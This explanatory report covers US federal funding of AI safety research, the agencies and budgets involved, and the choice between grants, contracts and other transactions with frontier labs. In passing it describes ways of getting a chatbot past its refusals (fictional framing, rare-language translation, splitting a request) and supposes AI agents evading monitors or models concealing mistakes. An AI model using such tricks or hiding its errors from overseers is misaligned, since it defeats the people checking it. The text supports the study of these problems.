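# Federal funding for AI safety research and conflicts of interest with frontier AI companies

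## What AI safety research is, who does it and who pays for it

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Researchers study how AI models work internally, how to train them to pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to test their capabilities before public release. In the United States, the money comes from the companies that build the models, philanthropists, and a handful of federal agencies with different missions. The companies also do much of the research themselves and own the models that everyone else needs to do the rest.

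### Interpretability, robustness and evaluation

A language model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model's outputs are useful. Nobody writes down the rules the model ends up following. Interpretability researchers try to recover some of those rules by studying what happens inside the model. A researcher might compare a model's internal activity when it writes sound code with its activity when it writes code containing a security hole, find a pattern that goes with the bad code, and suppress it. If the holes stop appearing, the pattern probably helped cause them, and an inspector could watch for it later.

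A robust AI system behaves well even when its input is strange or hostile. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. A robustness researcher would then rewrite the request as a scene in a novel, translate it into a language with few speakers, or break it into ten innocent-looking questions, and count how often the chatbot answers.

Evaluation means measuring what a model can do and what it will do. For example, in October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the federal government's AI testing center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that the questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help someone make a good material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally right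 about half the time, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models that recognized a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. These are Scale's own figures, from materials it shared with FedScoop.

Alignment researchers try to give a model the aims its developers want it to have. Control researchers assume that this may fail, and design monitoring, permissions and shutdown procedures to limit the damage.

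The line between AI safety research and ordinary AI research is blurry. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is safer in some respects and also easier to sell. A robustness result may stop a model from giving out weapon recipes or stop a bank's chatbot from embarrassing the bank. Work counts as safety research when its purpose is to prevent serious harm, but budget tables don't show purpose well.

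### Labs, universities and nonprofits

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Federal research agencies use the term "performer" for an organization that carries out federally supported research. Universities, nonprofits, national laboratories and companies can all be performers, so the term can include frontier labs.

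So much safety work happens inside frontier labs most obviously because they hold the weights. Outsiders can usually only send text to a commercial model and read the text it returns. That is enough for many robustness and evaluation experiments, but not for the security-hole experiment above, which requires reading and altering the activity inside the model. Some developers publish their weights, and academics do a good deal of interpretability work on those models, but they are generally not the most capable ones. Whether a finding on an open model carries over to a stronger closed one is itself a research question.

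Training data matters because a model that saw the test questions during training will look better than it is. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that the point of DualChem was to hold the questions back so that no model had seen them. An outside tester can keep a new test secret, but only the developer can check the training records for questions from an older one.

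A lack of computing power also limits safety research. Some safety questions can only be settled by training a model twice, once with the suspected cause of a problem and once without it, and few institutions could afford even one training run at frontier scale. The government tries to narrow the gap through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, which gives researchers access to computing and data. Congress gave the pilot $30 million for fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and that money must cover AI research of every kind.

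Most specialist staff work at the organizations that have the computing power. People who built a model know things about it that never reach a published paper, and their employer decides what they may discuss. Universities, meanwhile, have trouble maintaining their research staff. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes Eric Yu, an AI research scholar at the University of North Carolina, who said that his computer science department had limited itself to three graduate research scholars starting in 2024 for lack of funds. Yu also said that many professors rely on National Science Foundation money because its terms are more neutral. His account of one department is weak evidence about universities in general, but his remark about neutrality offers a reason for public funding that is unrelated to the amount.

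Frontier labs, universities and nonprofits tend to do different kinds of safety research. Frontier labs do the work that requires access to the internals of their newest models. Universities work on theory, open models and methods that others can reuse, and a federal program called AI Forge has them pursue questions that frontier companies helped frame. Nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do, specialize in testing and in scrutinizing the labs' work, usually with the labs' permission.

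Nobody knows well how big each part is. Stephen McAleese tallied the field organization by organization in 2025 and counted roughly 600 full-time people in technical safety work and another 500 in governance and other non-technical work. This kind of tally will tend to miss people like a professor who has worked on robustness for a decade without ever calling it safety. Headcount is also a poor guide to spending, because one lab researcher may have more computing power available than a whole university group.

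### The federal funders

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, mostly through awards to universities. It supports AI research of all kinds and has at times run programs specifically on safety, such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which opened in 2023.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) instead hires program managers for limited terms, and each of them assembles research teams to work on a technical problem for a few years. In its GARD program, researchers looked for defenses against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) runs similar programs for the intelligence agencies. In its TrojAI program, researchers built tools to detect hidden triggers planted in a model during training. IARPA's budget is classified.

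The Department of Energy (DOE) owns national laboratories that house some of the world's largest supercomputers and employ people who know enough about nuclear weapons to judge whether a model's answer about them is dangerous. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would give the department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, but this total is a poor guide to its AI spending. The House bill would give the department's Office of Science, the part closest to university research, $8.53 billion, which is $125 million more than in 2026, according to an unsigned newsletter, *Appropriations Update*.

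The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, is the smallest of these bodies and the only one whose main job is to test AI models. It does some of this testing under voluntary agreements with the models' developers. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the budget papers for 2026 and 2027 use the old name.

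CAISI had no permanent leader when the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could now be softened in deference to the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI also has no statute of its own. A House committee advanced a bill in June that would provide one and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House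 Science* (2026).

### What Congress has given them

NSF had about $8.8 billion in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the president requested $4.0 billion for 2027, Liu reports. The House and Senate appropriations committees have both proposed more than that. The House committee's bill has $7.0 billion, about 20 percent below the current level, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science societies. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $8.8 billion, according to its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) calls the Senate's proposal for NSF a modest increase.

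| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | 2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF ($ billion) | 8.8 | 8.75 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| NIST ($ billion) | 1.16 | 1.85 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.1 |

None of the amounts in the 2027 columns has become law. A stopgap funds the government at largely 2026 levels through December 11, and the Senate has not passed any of its twelve spending bills, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the senator in line to chair the appropriations committee wants to delay the decision on 2027 funding until after that.

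Money that Congress has appropriated can also be held up before it reaches laboratories. At a House hearing in July, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. He said he was not aware of the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

The total in the NIST row appears to jump in 2026, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented for the agency in June, shows that $663 million of it was for projects chosen by individual members of Congress. Funding for the laboratory programs, which include the AI work, fell from $857 million to $844 million. The 2027 request would reduce it to $729 million, and the House bill would reduce it to slightly less than that.

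### The $55 million

For 2026, Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, out of "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science as a whole. The $55 million is often mistaken for CAISI's own budget. Both amounts are in the explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, that accompanied the 2026 spending law, Public Law 119-74. The president signed the law on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). House members who wrote to the appropriators in April to ask for more money also interpreted the amounts this way in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

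An explanatory statement contains directions from the committees that wrote the bill. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives this statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as if it came from a House-Senate conference committee. Its directions carry less force than an amount written into the law, but an agency that ignored them would have to answer to the same committees the following year.

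CAISI's actual budget is a little uncertain. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Gates and Szakal start from $11.0 million and would raise it to $28.0 million in 2027. The difference between the two starting figures may be rounding or a small sum from elsewhere in NIST, but it is minor next to the proposed increase. If Congress agreed, CAISI's budget would more than double while the NIST laboratories around it shrank.

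### AI money that is not safety money

Much larger sums go to AI in general, mostly for purposes other than safety. Liu describes a $293 million DOE funding call, part of the Genesis Mission, for teams to apply AI to problems in fields such as manufacturing, biotechnology and nuclear energy. The $5 billion that the White House pledged in July is also for using AI in science. Kovac notes that this money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so adding it to their budgets would count some of the money twice.

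NSF says it invests over $700 million a year in AI, on a page it has retitled *Super Intelligence* because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to use that term. The page's opening summary does not list safety among the aims, which are new discoveries, their transfer to American enterprise, and a workforce for "global leadership and economic competitiveness". Some of the $700 million certainly pays for safety research, but the figure covers the whole field, so it doesn't show how much. Calculating a federal total for safety would require going through the awards one at a time and deciding whether each counts as safety research, which has no clear boundary, and outsiders could not do this for IARPA's awards.

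The White House explicitly called for AI safety research in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The plan says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes it hard to use AI in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommends a technology program on interpretability, control and robustness against adversaries, led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF as partners. It also recommends giving these subjects priority in the next national plan for AI research and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. The plan does not specify funding for any of these proposals.

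The request is also hard to find in CAISI's plans for the extra $17 million. Gates and Szakal list testing for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, analysis of Chinese frontier models, and assessments of how fast AI is progressing. All of this is useful evaluation work, but the list does not include interpretability or control.

### The developer as witness

Few people can tell an agency whether a frontier model conceals its reasoning or how easily its refusals break. The best placed are the developer's own employees, who have the weights, the training records and the computers, and could start almost immediately. But their employer sells the model, so a reassuring result helps it win customers and avoid regulation, while an alarming one may delay a release or lose it a government contract.

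A company can have a conflict of interest even when it acts in good faith. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. The request may well be sincere, but the center exists to test models such as OpenAI's. The company with the best access to evidence about a model also gains or loses depending on what the tests find.

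## Grants, cooperative agreements and procurement contracts

Federal agencies usually fund AI safety research through grants, cooperative agreements or procurement contracts. The choice affects who picks the research question, who owns the results and whether a company can profit from the work. The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 requires agencies to choose based on what the money is for.

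### The purpose test

An agency must use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire property or services "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government". When its main purpose is to support a public purpose authorized by federal law, it must use an assistance award, either a grant or a cooperative agreement. It uses a grant if it doesn't expect to be substantially involved in the work, and a cooperative agreement if it does. These rules are in 31 U.S.C. 6303 to 6305, and the official text is in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021).

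Substantial involvement is a matter of degree. An agency is substantially involved if its own scientists help design the experiments or run some of them, or if the recipient needs the agency's approval at the end of each stage before starting the next. Reading progress reports and occasionally visiting the laboratory don't count, because every funder does that.

Whether an award is a procurement contract depends on its main purpose, not on who receives it or what the agency calls it. The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act refers to states, local governments and any "other recipient", so a university can hold a contract and a company can hold a grant. The Department of Housing and Urban Development paid state housing agencies to administer rent subsidies under what it called cooperative agreements. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled, in *CMS Contract Management Services v. Massachusetts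 Housing Finance Agency*, that these were procurement contracts because the department was mainly buying help with its own job. An agency that paid a nonprofit to run AI tests that were the agency's own responsibility could face the same argument.

The act lets an agency use a contract whenever it decides "in a specific instance" that one is appropriate, but has no matching exception for grants. The *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), is stricter. Under its Part 35, on research and development, agencies are to use contracts "only" when the main purpose is to acquire something.

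### Three cases

Suppose a university group wants to study how language models represent deception. The researchers would prompt an open model to give false answers to questions it normally gets right, record its internal activity, and look for a pattern that is absent when the model makes an ordinary mistake. If an agency funds the work because the public would benefit from a way to detect deceptive outputs, and has no immediate use for the results itself, the award is a grant. If scientists at a national laboratory were going to run half the experiments on their own supercomputer, it would be a cooperative agreement. The government might use the method itself one day, but that is true of nearly all the research it funds and doesn't make the award a procurement contract.

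Suppose an agency wants to know how often a chatbot that answers questions about veterans' benefits gives wrong answers or reveals personal data. The agency will use the results to decide whether to deploy the chatbot, so it needs a procurement contract, even if a university does the testing and later publishes the method.

This test also depends on the contract for the chatbot. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that agencies mostly buy AI as ordinary commercial software, starting from the vendor's standard terms. An agency that orders from the government's pre-negotiated schedule of contracts generally can't override the terms already in it. Tillipman argues that buying this way makes it hard for agencies to obtain audit rights and adequate transparency.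 If the vendor's terms forbid outsiders to probe the model, the agency has to negotiate an exception when it buys the chatbot, because it can't give the tester a permission it doesn't have.

In the third case, which is harder, an agency and a nonprofit build a benchmark together to measure whether AI agents evade monitoring. Agency staff write some of the tasks, review the others and run the trials on government computers. If the main purpose is to create a public benchmark that any developer or academic can use, the agency should fund the nonprofit through a cooperative agreement. If the agency mainly wants a test for its own evaluations of new models, it is buying the test and needs a procurement contract, however closely the two staffs work together.

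Most useful benchmarks would serve both purposes, so an official has to decide which one is principal. The agency could also split the project, supporting the public tasks through a cooperative agreement and buying a secret set of tasks for its own use under a contract. The act has a section on using different instruments for different parts of a project that draws on more than one program or appropriation.

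### The rules in force in November 2026

The purpose test has barely changed in decades, but the government is rewriting the rules for both assistance awards (grants and cooperative agreements) and procurement contracts. Assistance awards are governed by part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR 200), known as the Uniform Guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) introduced it in 2013 and revised it in 2020 and April 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a much larger revision, which the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) summarizes.

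Congress then used the stopgap spending law of September 2 to bar OMB from completing the revision before December 11, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). In early November, OMB was still arranging to consult tribal governments about the revision, according to The Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026). The 2024 version therefore still applies.

The proposed change that matters most to researchers would make grants easier to cancel. Under the 2024 rules, an agency may end a grant if the award's terms allow it, and those terms can permit ending work that no longer fits the agency's priorities. NSF ended more than a thousand grants on this ground in 2025, and courts ordered it to restore some of them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, the proposal would let an agency end a grant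 whenever doing so is in the agency's interest, judged by its priorities at the time. Canceling a grant would then be about as easy as canceling a contract. A university group would have less protection than it has now if its findings annoyed an administration or a company that the administration favored.

For contracts, agencies already follow a rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that has not formally replaced the old one. They do so through "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the published regulation. The General Services Administration, for example, has ordered its purchasing staff to follow the new Part 35 instead of the old one. Nearly all agencies have adopted such deviations, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

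Formal rulemaking began in June, when OMB (2026) announced the first of three batches of proposed rules. By September 18 the government had issued eight of its twelve planned rules. Comments on the latest batch closed on October 19, and the proposals include no date for final rules. So a contracting officer who buys safety research this month will normally use the deviation text.

### The instruments compared

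The table gives the usual position under these rules. Individual awards can differ, and agencies have supplements of their own.

| | Grant | Cooperative agreement | Procurement contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The researcher, within the agency's program | The researcher and the agency together | The agency, though bidders may propose the approach |
| What the performer must deliver | Progress reports and a reasonable effort | The same, plus its share of the joint work | Whatever the contract lists, such as reports, software or test results |
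| Who may stop the work | The recipient, or the agency on grounds in the award's terms | The same, and the agency may withhold approval of the next stage | The agency, at any time, if it pays for work done and the cost of closing down |
| Publication | The researcher decides | The researcher decides, subject to any joint plan | Usually free for fundamental research; otherwise the agency can require prior review |
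| Inventions | The performer may keep them; the government gets a free license | The same | The same, with exceptions for large companies at some agencies |
| Data and software | The performer owns them; the government may use them for federal purposes | The same | The government gets broad rights in what it paid for and narrow rights in what the performer already had |
| Allowable costs | Costs that 2 CFR 200 permits; companies often follow FAR Part 31 | The same | FAR Part 31 for companies paid by cost; otherwise the agreed price |
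| Profit | None, unless the award expressly permits it | None, unless the award expressly permits it | Yes; on research at cost plus a fixed fee, up to 15 percent of estimated cost |

The invention rules are nearly the same for grants, cooperative agreements and procurement contracts because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 covers all three. A university, other nonprofit or small business that invents something with federal money may keep the patent if it reports the invention and claims ownership on time. The government receives a permanent, royalty-free license for its own use. If the owner doesn't take reasonable steps to put the invention to use, the funding agency can force the owner to license it to others, a power known as "march-in". No agency used this power in the act's first forty years.

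The Bayh-Dole Act gives only nonprofits and small businesses the right to keep patents on inventions they make with federal funding. A presidential memorandum of 1983 and an executive order of 1987 extended the policy to large companies as far as other laws allow. At the Department of Energy, a separate statute gives the government the rights to inventions that large companies make with the department's funding, unless the department waives its claim. At other agencies, a frontier lab could generally patent an interpretability method developed with public money, use it in its own products and refuse to license it to a rival. The public would still benefit from one company's safer product, but an agency funding the work to make the whole industry's models safer would want to negotiate wider licensing before making the award.

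Patents matter less in AI safety research than in medicine, because researchers mostly produce papers, code, datasets and model weights. A grant recipient owns its copyrights, but the government may use the work for federal purposes and let others do so on its behalf. Under the standard civilian contract clause, the government gets unlimited rights in data the contractor first produces under the contract, but much narrower rights in material the contractor developed at its own expense.

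The Defense Department allocates rights according to who paid for development. According to Wiley, the proposed civilian rules would adopt a similar system, with a table where bidders list the material they want to protect. In most cases, the government would still buy commercial software under the vendor's ordinary license.

Under these rules, an agency can receive everything it paid for and still be unable to use it. For example, an agency might hire a frontier lab to build a monitor that reads the internal activity of the lab's newest model and flags deceptive outputs. If the lab trained the model with its own money, it keeps the weights private. The agency gets broad rights in the monitor's code, but the monitor works only on that model, so nobody outside the lab can run the monitor without the weights. An agency that wants an independent check has to negotiate access to the model as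 a separate term.

Contract researchers also have a reporting duty that commercial vendors rarely face. The *FAR Overhaul* requires research contracts to include scientific and technical reports as a permanent record of the work, and says agencies should share results with the rest of the government and the private sector. Security and data-protection rules can override this.

### From announcement to award

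In an ordinary purchase, an agency describes the work it wants and bidders compete to do it. This doesn't suit research well, because the agency often doesn't know which method will succeed. It can instead publish a broad agency announcement (BAA), which describes a problem and invites different ideas for solving it. The *FAR Overhaul* allows BAAs only for basic research, applied research, and development that isn't tied to a specific system, and only when the agency reasonably expects meaningful proposals that take varied approaches.

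DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) asked for tools to test whether an adversary could fool the AI in military ground vehicles and drones. The program mainly covers models that interpret sensor data, such as those that recognize objects in images, rather than chatbots. DARPA criticizes earlier research for making attacks too easy. The attackers often had full access to the model's weights and perfect control of its input, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen in the field.

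DARPA published the announcement on March 12, 2025 and met prospective bidders the same day. In slides with the same title as the announcement, the program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian (2025), allotted twenty minutes to the contracts office before his own presentation of the program. Bidders then sent in written questions, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists at least 79. One question was about US permanent residents. DARPA answered that they might take part in some capacity, but not in the classified or otherwise controlled parts of the work. This restriction could exclude many graduate students.

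Short abstracts were due on March 31 and full proposals on May 6, eight weeks after publication. An abstract lets a bidder find out whether DARPA is interested before spending weeks on a full proposal. Each bidder could apply either to build attack tools or to combine everyone's tools into a single kit. DARPA expected to make several awards for building tools and one for combining them.

Scientific or peer reviewers then evaluate each proposal in writing against the criteria in the announcement. They don't have to rank the proposals against one another, since the proposals may have little in common. The agency selects proposals based on technical merit, importance to its programs and the availability of funds. It also considers cost, mainly to check that the estimate is realistic and reasonable. DARPA issued the SABER announcement under the old FAR, but the new FAR keeps the same three grounds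 for selection.

After a proposal is selected, a contracting officer still has to settle the tasks, price, reporting schedule and data rights with the winner, and the proposal can fail at this stage. DARPA offered SABER's winners either a procurement contract or an other transaction, a more flexible agreement exempt from most procurement rules. It didn't offer grants. This fits the purpose test, since the military wants the tools for its own use.

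Under the announcement, existing government research teams lend the vehicles and drones, and the SABER contractors supply the attack tools. A government team, which may include national laboratories and federally sponsored research centers, designs the exercises and measures the results. This matters for conflicts of interest because the organizations whose systems are under test don't grade the outcome. Each exercise consists of four experiments over nine months. In the first month the testers use only existing tools, to set a baseline for the contractors' new ones.

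### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's main program dedicated to AI safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), used grants. It opened in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF ran it in partnership with the foundation Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers.

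The program funded foundational research on systems that learn from data and whose designers could ensure their safety "with high levels of confidence". NSF explained that greater accuracy and efficiency would not be enough to ensure safety. Systems also had to withstand extreme events, and their operators had to monitor them for anomalous and unsafe behavior. Applicants could choose their own problems within these aims.

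Later in 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for the first round. According to ExecutiveGov, the money went to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. One group proposed learning algorithms that take safety into account during training. Another worked on distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the whole range of outcomes an action might have, not only the average. This helps when the average outcome is acceptable but the worst is a crash. A third combined reinforcement learning with formal specifications, which are precise statements of what the system must and must not do.

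NSF included generative AI in the program's scope, but these examples have more to do with robots and vehicles than with the internals of large language models. The same is true of a later award that credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy and appears to belong to the same program. According to GrantEngine, a site that lists grants, the award provides up to $400,000 through July 2027 for work that includes tests on small self-driving cars. NSF has archived the solicitation and no longer accepts proposals under it, though researchers may still be spending the money well into next year.

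The program is one example of funding safety research without a frontier lab as funder or performer, but it had a distant link to one. Good Ventures, one of its co-funders, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that this influenced any award. NSF judged the proposals by its usual criteria, and a project on self-driving cars has no obvious value to Anthropic. Still, co-funders can bring a private interest into a government program even when every recipient is a university.

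### Open-ended research and for-profit labs

A grant is usually the best instrument for open-ended safety research. A group researching deception might find after six months that the pattern it is studying appears whenever a model writes fiction, and that it needs a different experiment. Under a grant, the researchers can generally change their method without approval, which they need only for larger changes, such as a new objective or lead scientist. They would have to renegotiate a contract if, for example, they had promised a working detector by a certain date.

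Contracts can still work for uncertain research. DARPA uses them for ambitious work, often paying contractors' costs in return for their best efforts. But the proposed revision of the FAR would make fixed-price contracts the default and require extra justification and approval for anything else, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). A researcher who has to name a price for an unknown amount of work will either add a large margin or promise something easy. Officials could still use cost-based contracts, but some won't do the extra work to justify them.

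I would expect the opposite problem when an agency needs an answer by a deadline.

A grant is a poor fit there because a university would be allowed to spend two years on the chatbot question and then publish an answer to a slightly different one.

Cooperative agreements suit research that needs something only the government has, such as the Department of Energy's knowledge of nuclear weapons. But they also give agency staff a say in how the study is run. If those staff are under pressure to soften their findings, as critics fear at CAISI, the pressure can affect the outside researchers too.

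A for-profit lab can legally receive grants, cooperative agreements and procurement contracts. Contracts are the most straightforward, since companies are the usual contractors and can earn a fee. The *FAR Overhaul* says that research contracts should go to the organization with the best ideas and the most expertise, but adds that the organization's capabilities should not exceed the requirement. A frontier lab has a strong claim when the work needs the internals of its own model, but the limit on capabilities gives an agency a reason to choose a university when an open model would do.

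Companies can also receive grants and cooperative agreements if the program allows it. NSF's general rules let American companies apply, but many of its solicitations are open only to universities and nonprofits. Cost audits, reporting duties and the government's rights in data are more likely to deter a frontier lab than the ban on profit. The ban probably wouldn't deter a lab, because it has little to gain from a fee on a $1 million award. In 2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and according to Washington Technology it used other transactions for all four.

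## Other transactions, joint research agreements and prizes

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four frontier labs were other transactions (OTs), binding agreements that follow neither procurement nor grant rules. An agency can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to work with a company without paying it, or offer a prize for a particular result.

### An agreement defined by what it isn't

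No statute or regulation defines an other transaction (OT). Halchin (2011), in *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*, describes it as something that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. An OT still legally binds both sides. Only agencies that Congress has authorized can use one.

As a result, most of the usual rules don't apply, including the FAR and the Uniform Guidance. The Competition in Contracting Act doesn't apply either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*. Nor do the Bayh-Dole Act's patent rules, so the government has no automatic license to inventions made under an OT and no march-in power. An agency can write any of these protections into the agreement, but it has to bargain for each one.

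In 1989, Congress gave DARPA temporary authority to use other transactions (OTs). It later made the authority permanent and extended it to the whole Defense Department. Until the end of 2021, the department was supposed to use an OT for research only when a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement was not feasible or appropriate. Congress then removed that condition. In 2025, the Secretary of Defense made OTs the default for certain software programs, and the president ordered the department to prefer them more widely, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

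### Research agreements and prototype agreements

The Defense Department's authority to use other transactions comes from two sections of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Section 4021 covers research, and section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, covers prototypes. Congress's only change to section 4022 in 2025 corrected a misspelling, according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the section updated in September 2026.

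| | Research OT (section 4021) | Prototype OT (section 4022) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic, applied or advanced research | A prototype directly relevant to the department's personnel or systems |
| Cost sharing | Other parties at least match the government's money, where the department finds this practicable | Only if the project relies on the cost-sharing condition below |
| Competition | No requirement in the section | Competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable" |
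| Production afterwards | No special route | Possible without a new competition |
| Procurement ethics law | No provision in the section | Applies as it would to a procurement |

For a prototype OT, the project must meet one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
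- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive decides in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

Under section 4022, a prototype can be a proof of concept, a model, a business process or a new military use of a commercial technology. Suppose the Army plans to use a lab's language model to draft supply orders and wants to know when the model is concealing a mistake. A general study of how language models represent deception would be research, but building a monitor and testing it on Army supply orders would be a prototype, even if most of the work consisted of the same experiments.

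The lab would have a financial reason to call the project a prototype. The department would normally look for matching funds under a research other transaction (OT), but a lab that counts as nontraditional doesn't have to contribute any under a prototype OT. Officials also have a reason to stretch the definition of a prototype, because their superiors want more OTs. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) points out that executive orders and department directives call for wider use of OTs regardless of the type of project, while the statutes still limit them to research and prototyping.

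The cost of a prototype determines who has to approve it. Above $100 million, the head of the contracting activity must determine in writing that an OT is essential to the project's success. At DARPA and two other agencies, the director does this instead. Above $500 million, a more senior official generally has to find that the project serves critical national security objectives, and the department must notify Congress 30 days in advance. The agreements with the four labs, each worth up to $200 million, fall in the $100 million to $500 million range if the department expects to spend the full amount.

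### Whether a frontier lab is "nontraditional"

A frontier lab will usually count as a nontraditional defense contractor, however large it is. Under section 3014 of the same title of the U.S. Code, a company is nontraditional if it is not performing any defense contract or subcontract subject to "full coverage" under the Cost Accounting Standards, and has not performed one for at least a year before the solicitation. The standards are federal rules on how contractors track and allocate their costs.

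Many contracts do not trigger full coverage, including sales of commercial products and fixed-price contracts awarded after adequate competition. A lab could therefore sell the Pentagon access to its models on commercial terms for years and remain nontraditional. Tradewind AI's *Is my firm a Nontraditional Defense Contractor* says that even a company working exclusively on defense may be surprised to find that it qualifies. GAO classifies Microsoft as nontraditional, although the company received $1.7 billion through defense OTs from fiscal 2021 through 2024, the sixth-largest total of any vendor.

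OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would therefore probably all qualify, though each company's status depends on its recent contracts and on which legal entity signs the agreement. The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) argues that each company in a corporate family gets its own classification, so a subsidiary could qualify even if its parent didn't. Two government-contracts lawyers wrote the article as advisers to companies that want the status. They admit that new defense regulations could still try to treat a corporate family as one company.

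The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 made nontraditional status more valuable in December 2025. Under Section 1826, nontraditional contractors no longer have to certify their cost data, follow the cost principles in FAR Part 31 or maintain the accounting and purchasing systems the department requires of other contractors. The exemptions cover ordinary defense contracts as well as OTs. To reimpose any of these requirements, a senior contracting official has to justify the decision in writing and notify Congress within 60 days. The act also raised the contract threshold for the Cost Accounting Standards from $2.5 million to $35 million, which makes nontraditional status easier to keep.

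These changes should make frontier labs more willing to take part, but they leave officials with less information about what the work costs. A contracting officer must still find the price fair and reasonable, but now does so mainly by comparing it with market prices. This comparison is workable for chatbot subscriptions but much harder for a study of an unreleased model's internals, because only one company can do the work and nobody else has ever bought it.

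### Production without a new competition

The department can buy the finished product from a company without a new competition if it chose that company competitively for the prototype and the company completed the prototype successfully. The original announcement doesn't have to mention production. If the production award will exceed $100 million, a senior official must find the award essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress.

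The rule protects a company that has proved its idea works from losing the sale to a cheaper imitator. But it also means that a small first competition can decide who gets a much larger contract. In the Army example, several teams might compete to build a monitor for a few supply offices. If the lab that made the model won, and the department judged its monitor a success, the department could buy the monitor for every office that uses the model without holding another competition, even if a university group had a better method a year later.

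The department also decides what counts as success. For a safety monitor, the department should set the criteria before the trial, including how many concealed mistakes the monitor must catch and who plants them. Otherwise the lab and the officials who chose that lab would both have reasons to call a mediocre result a success.

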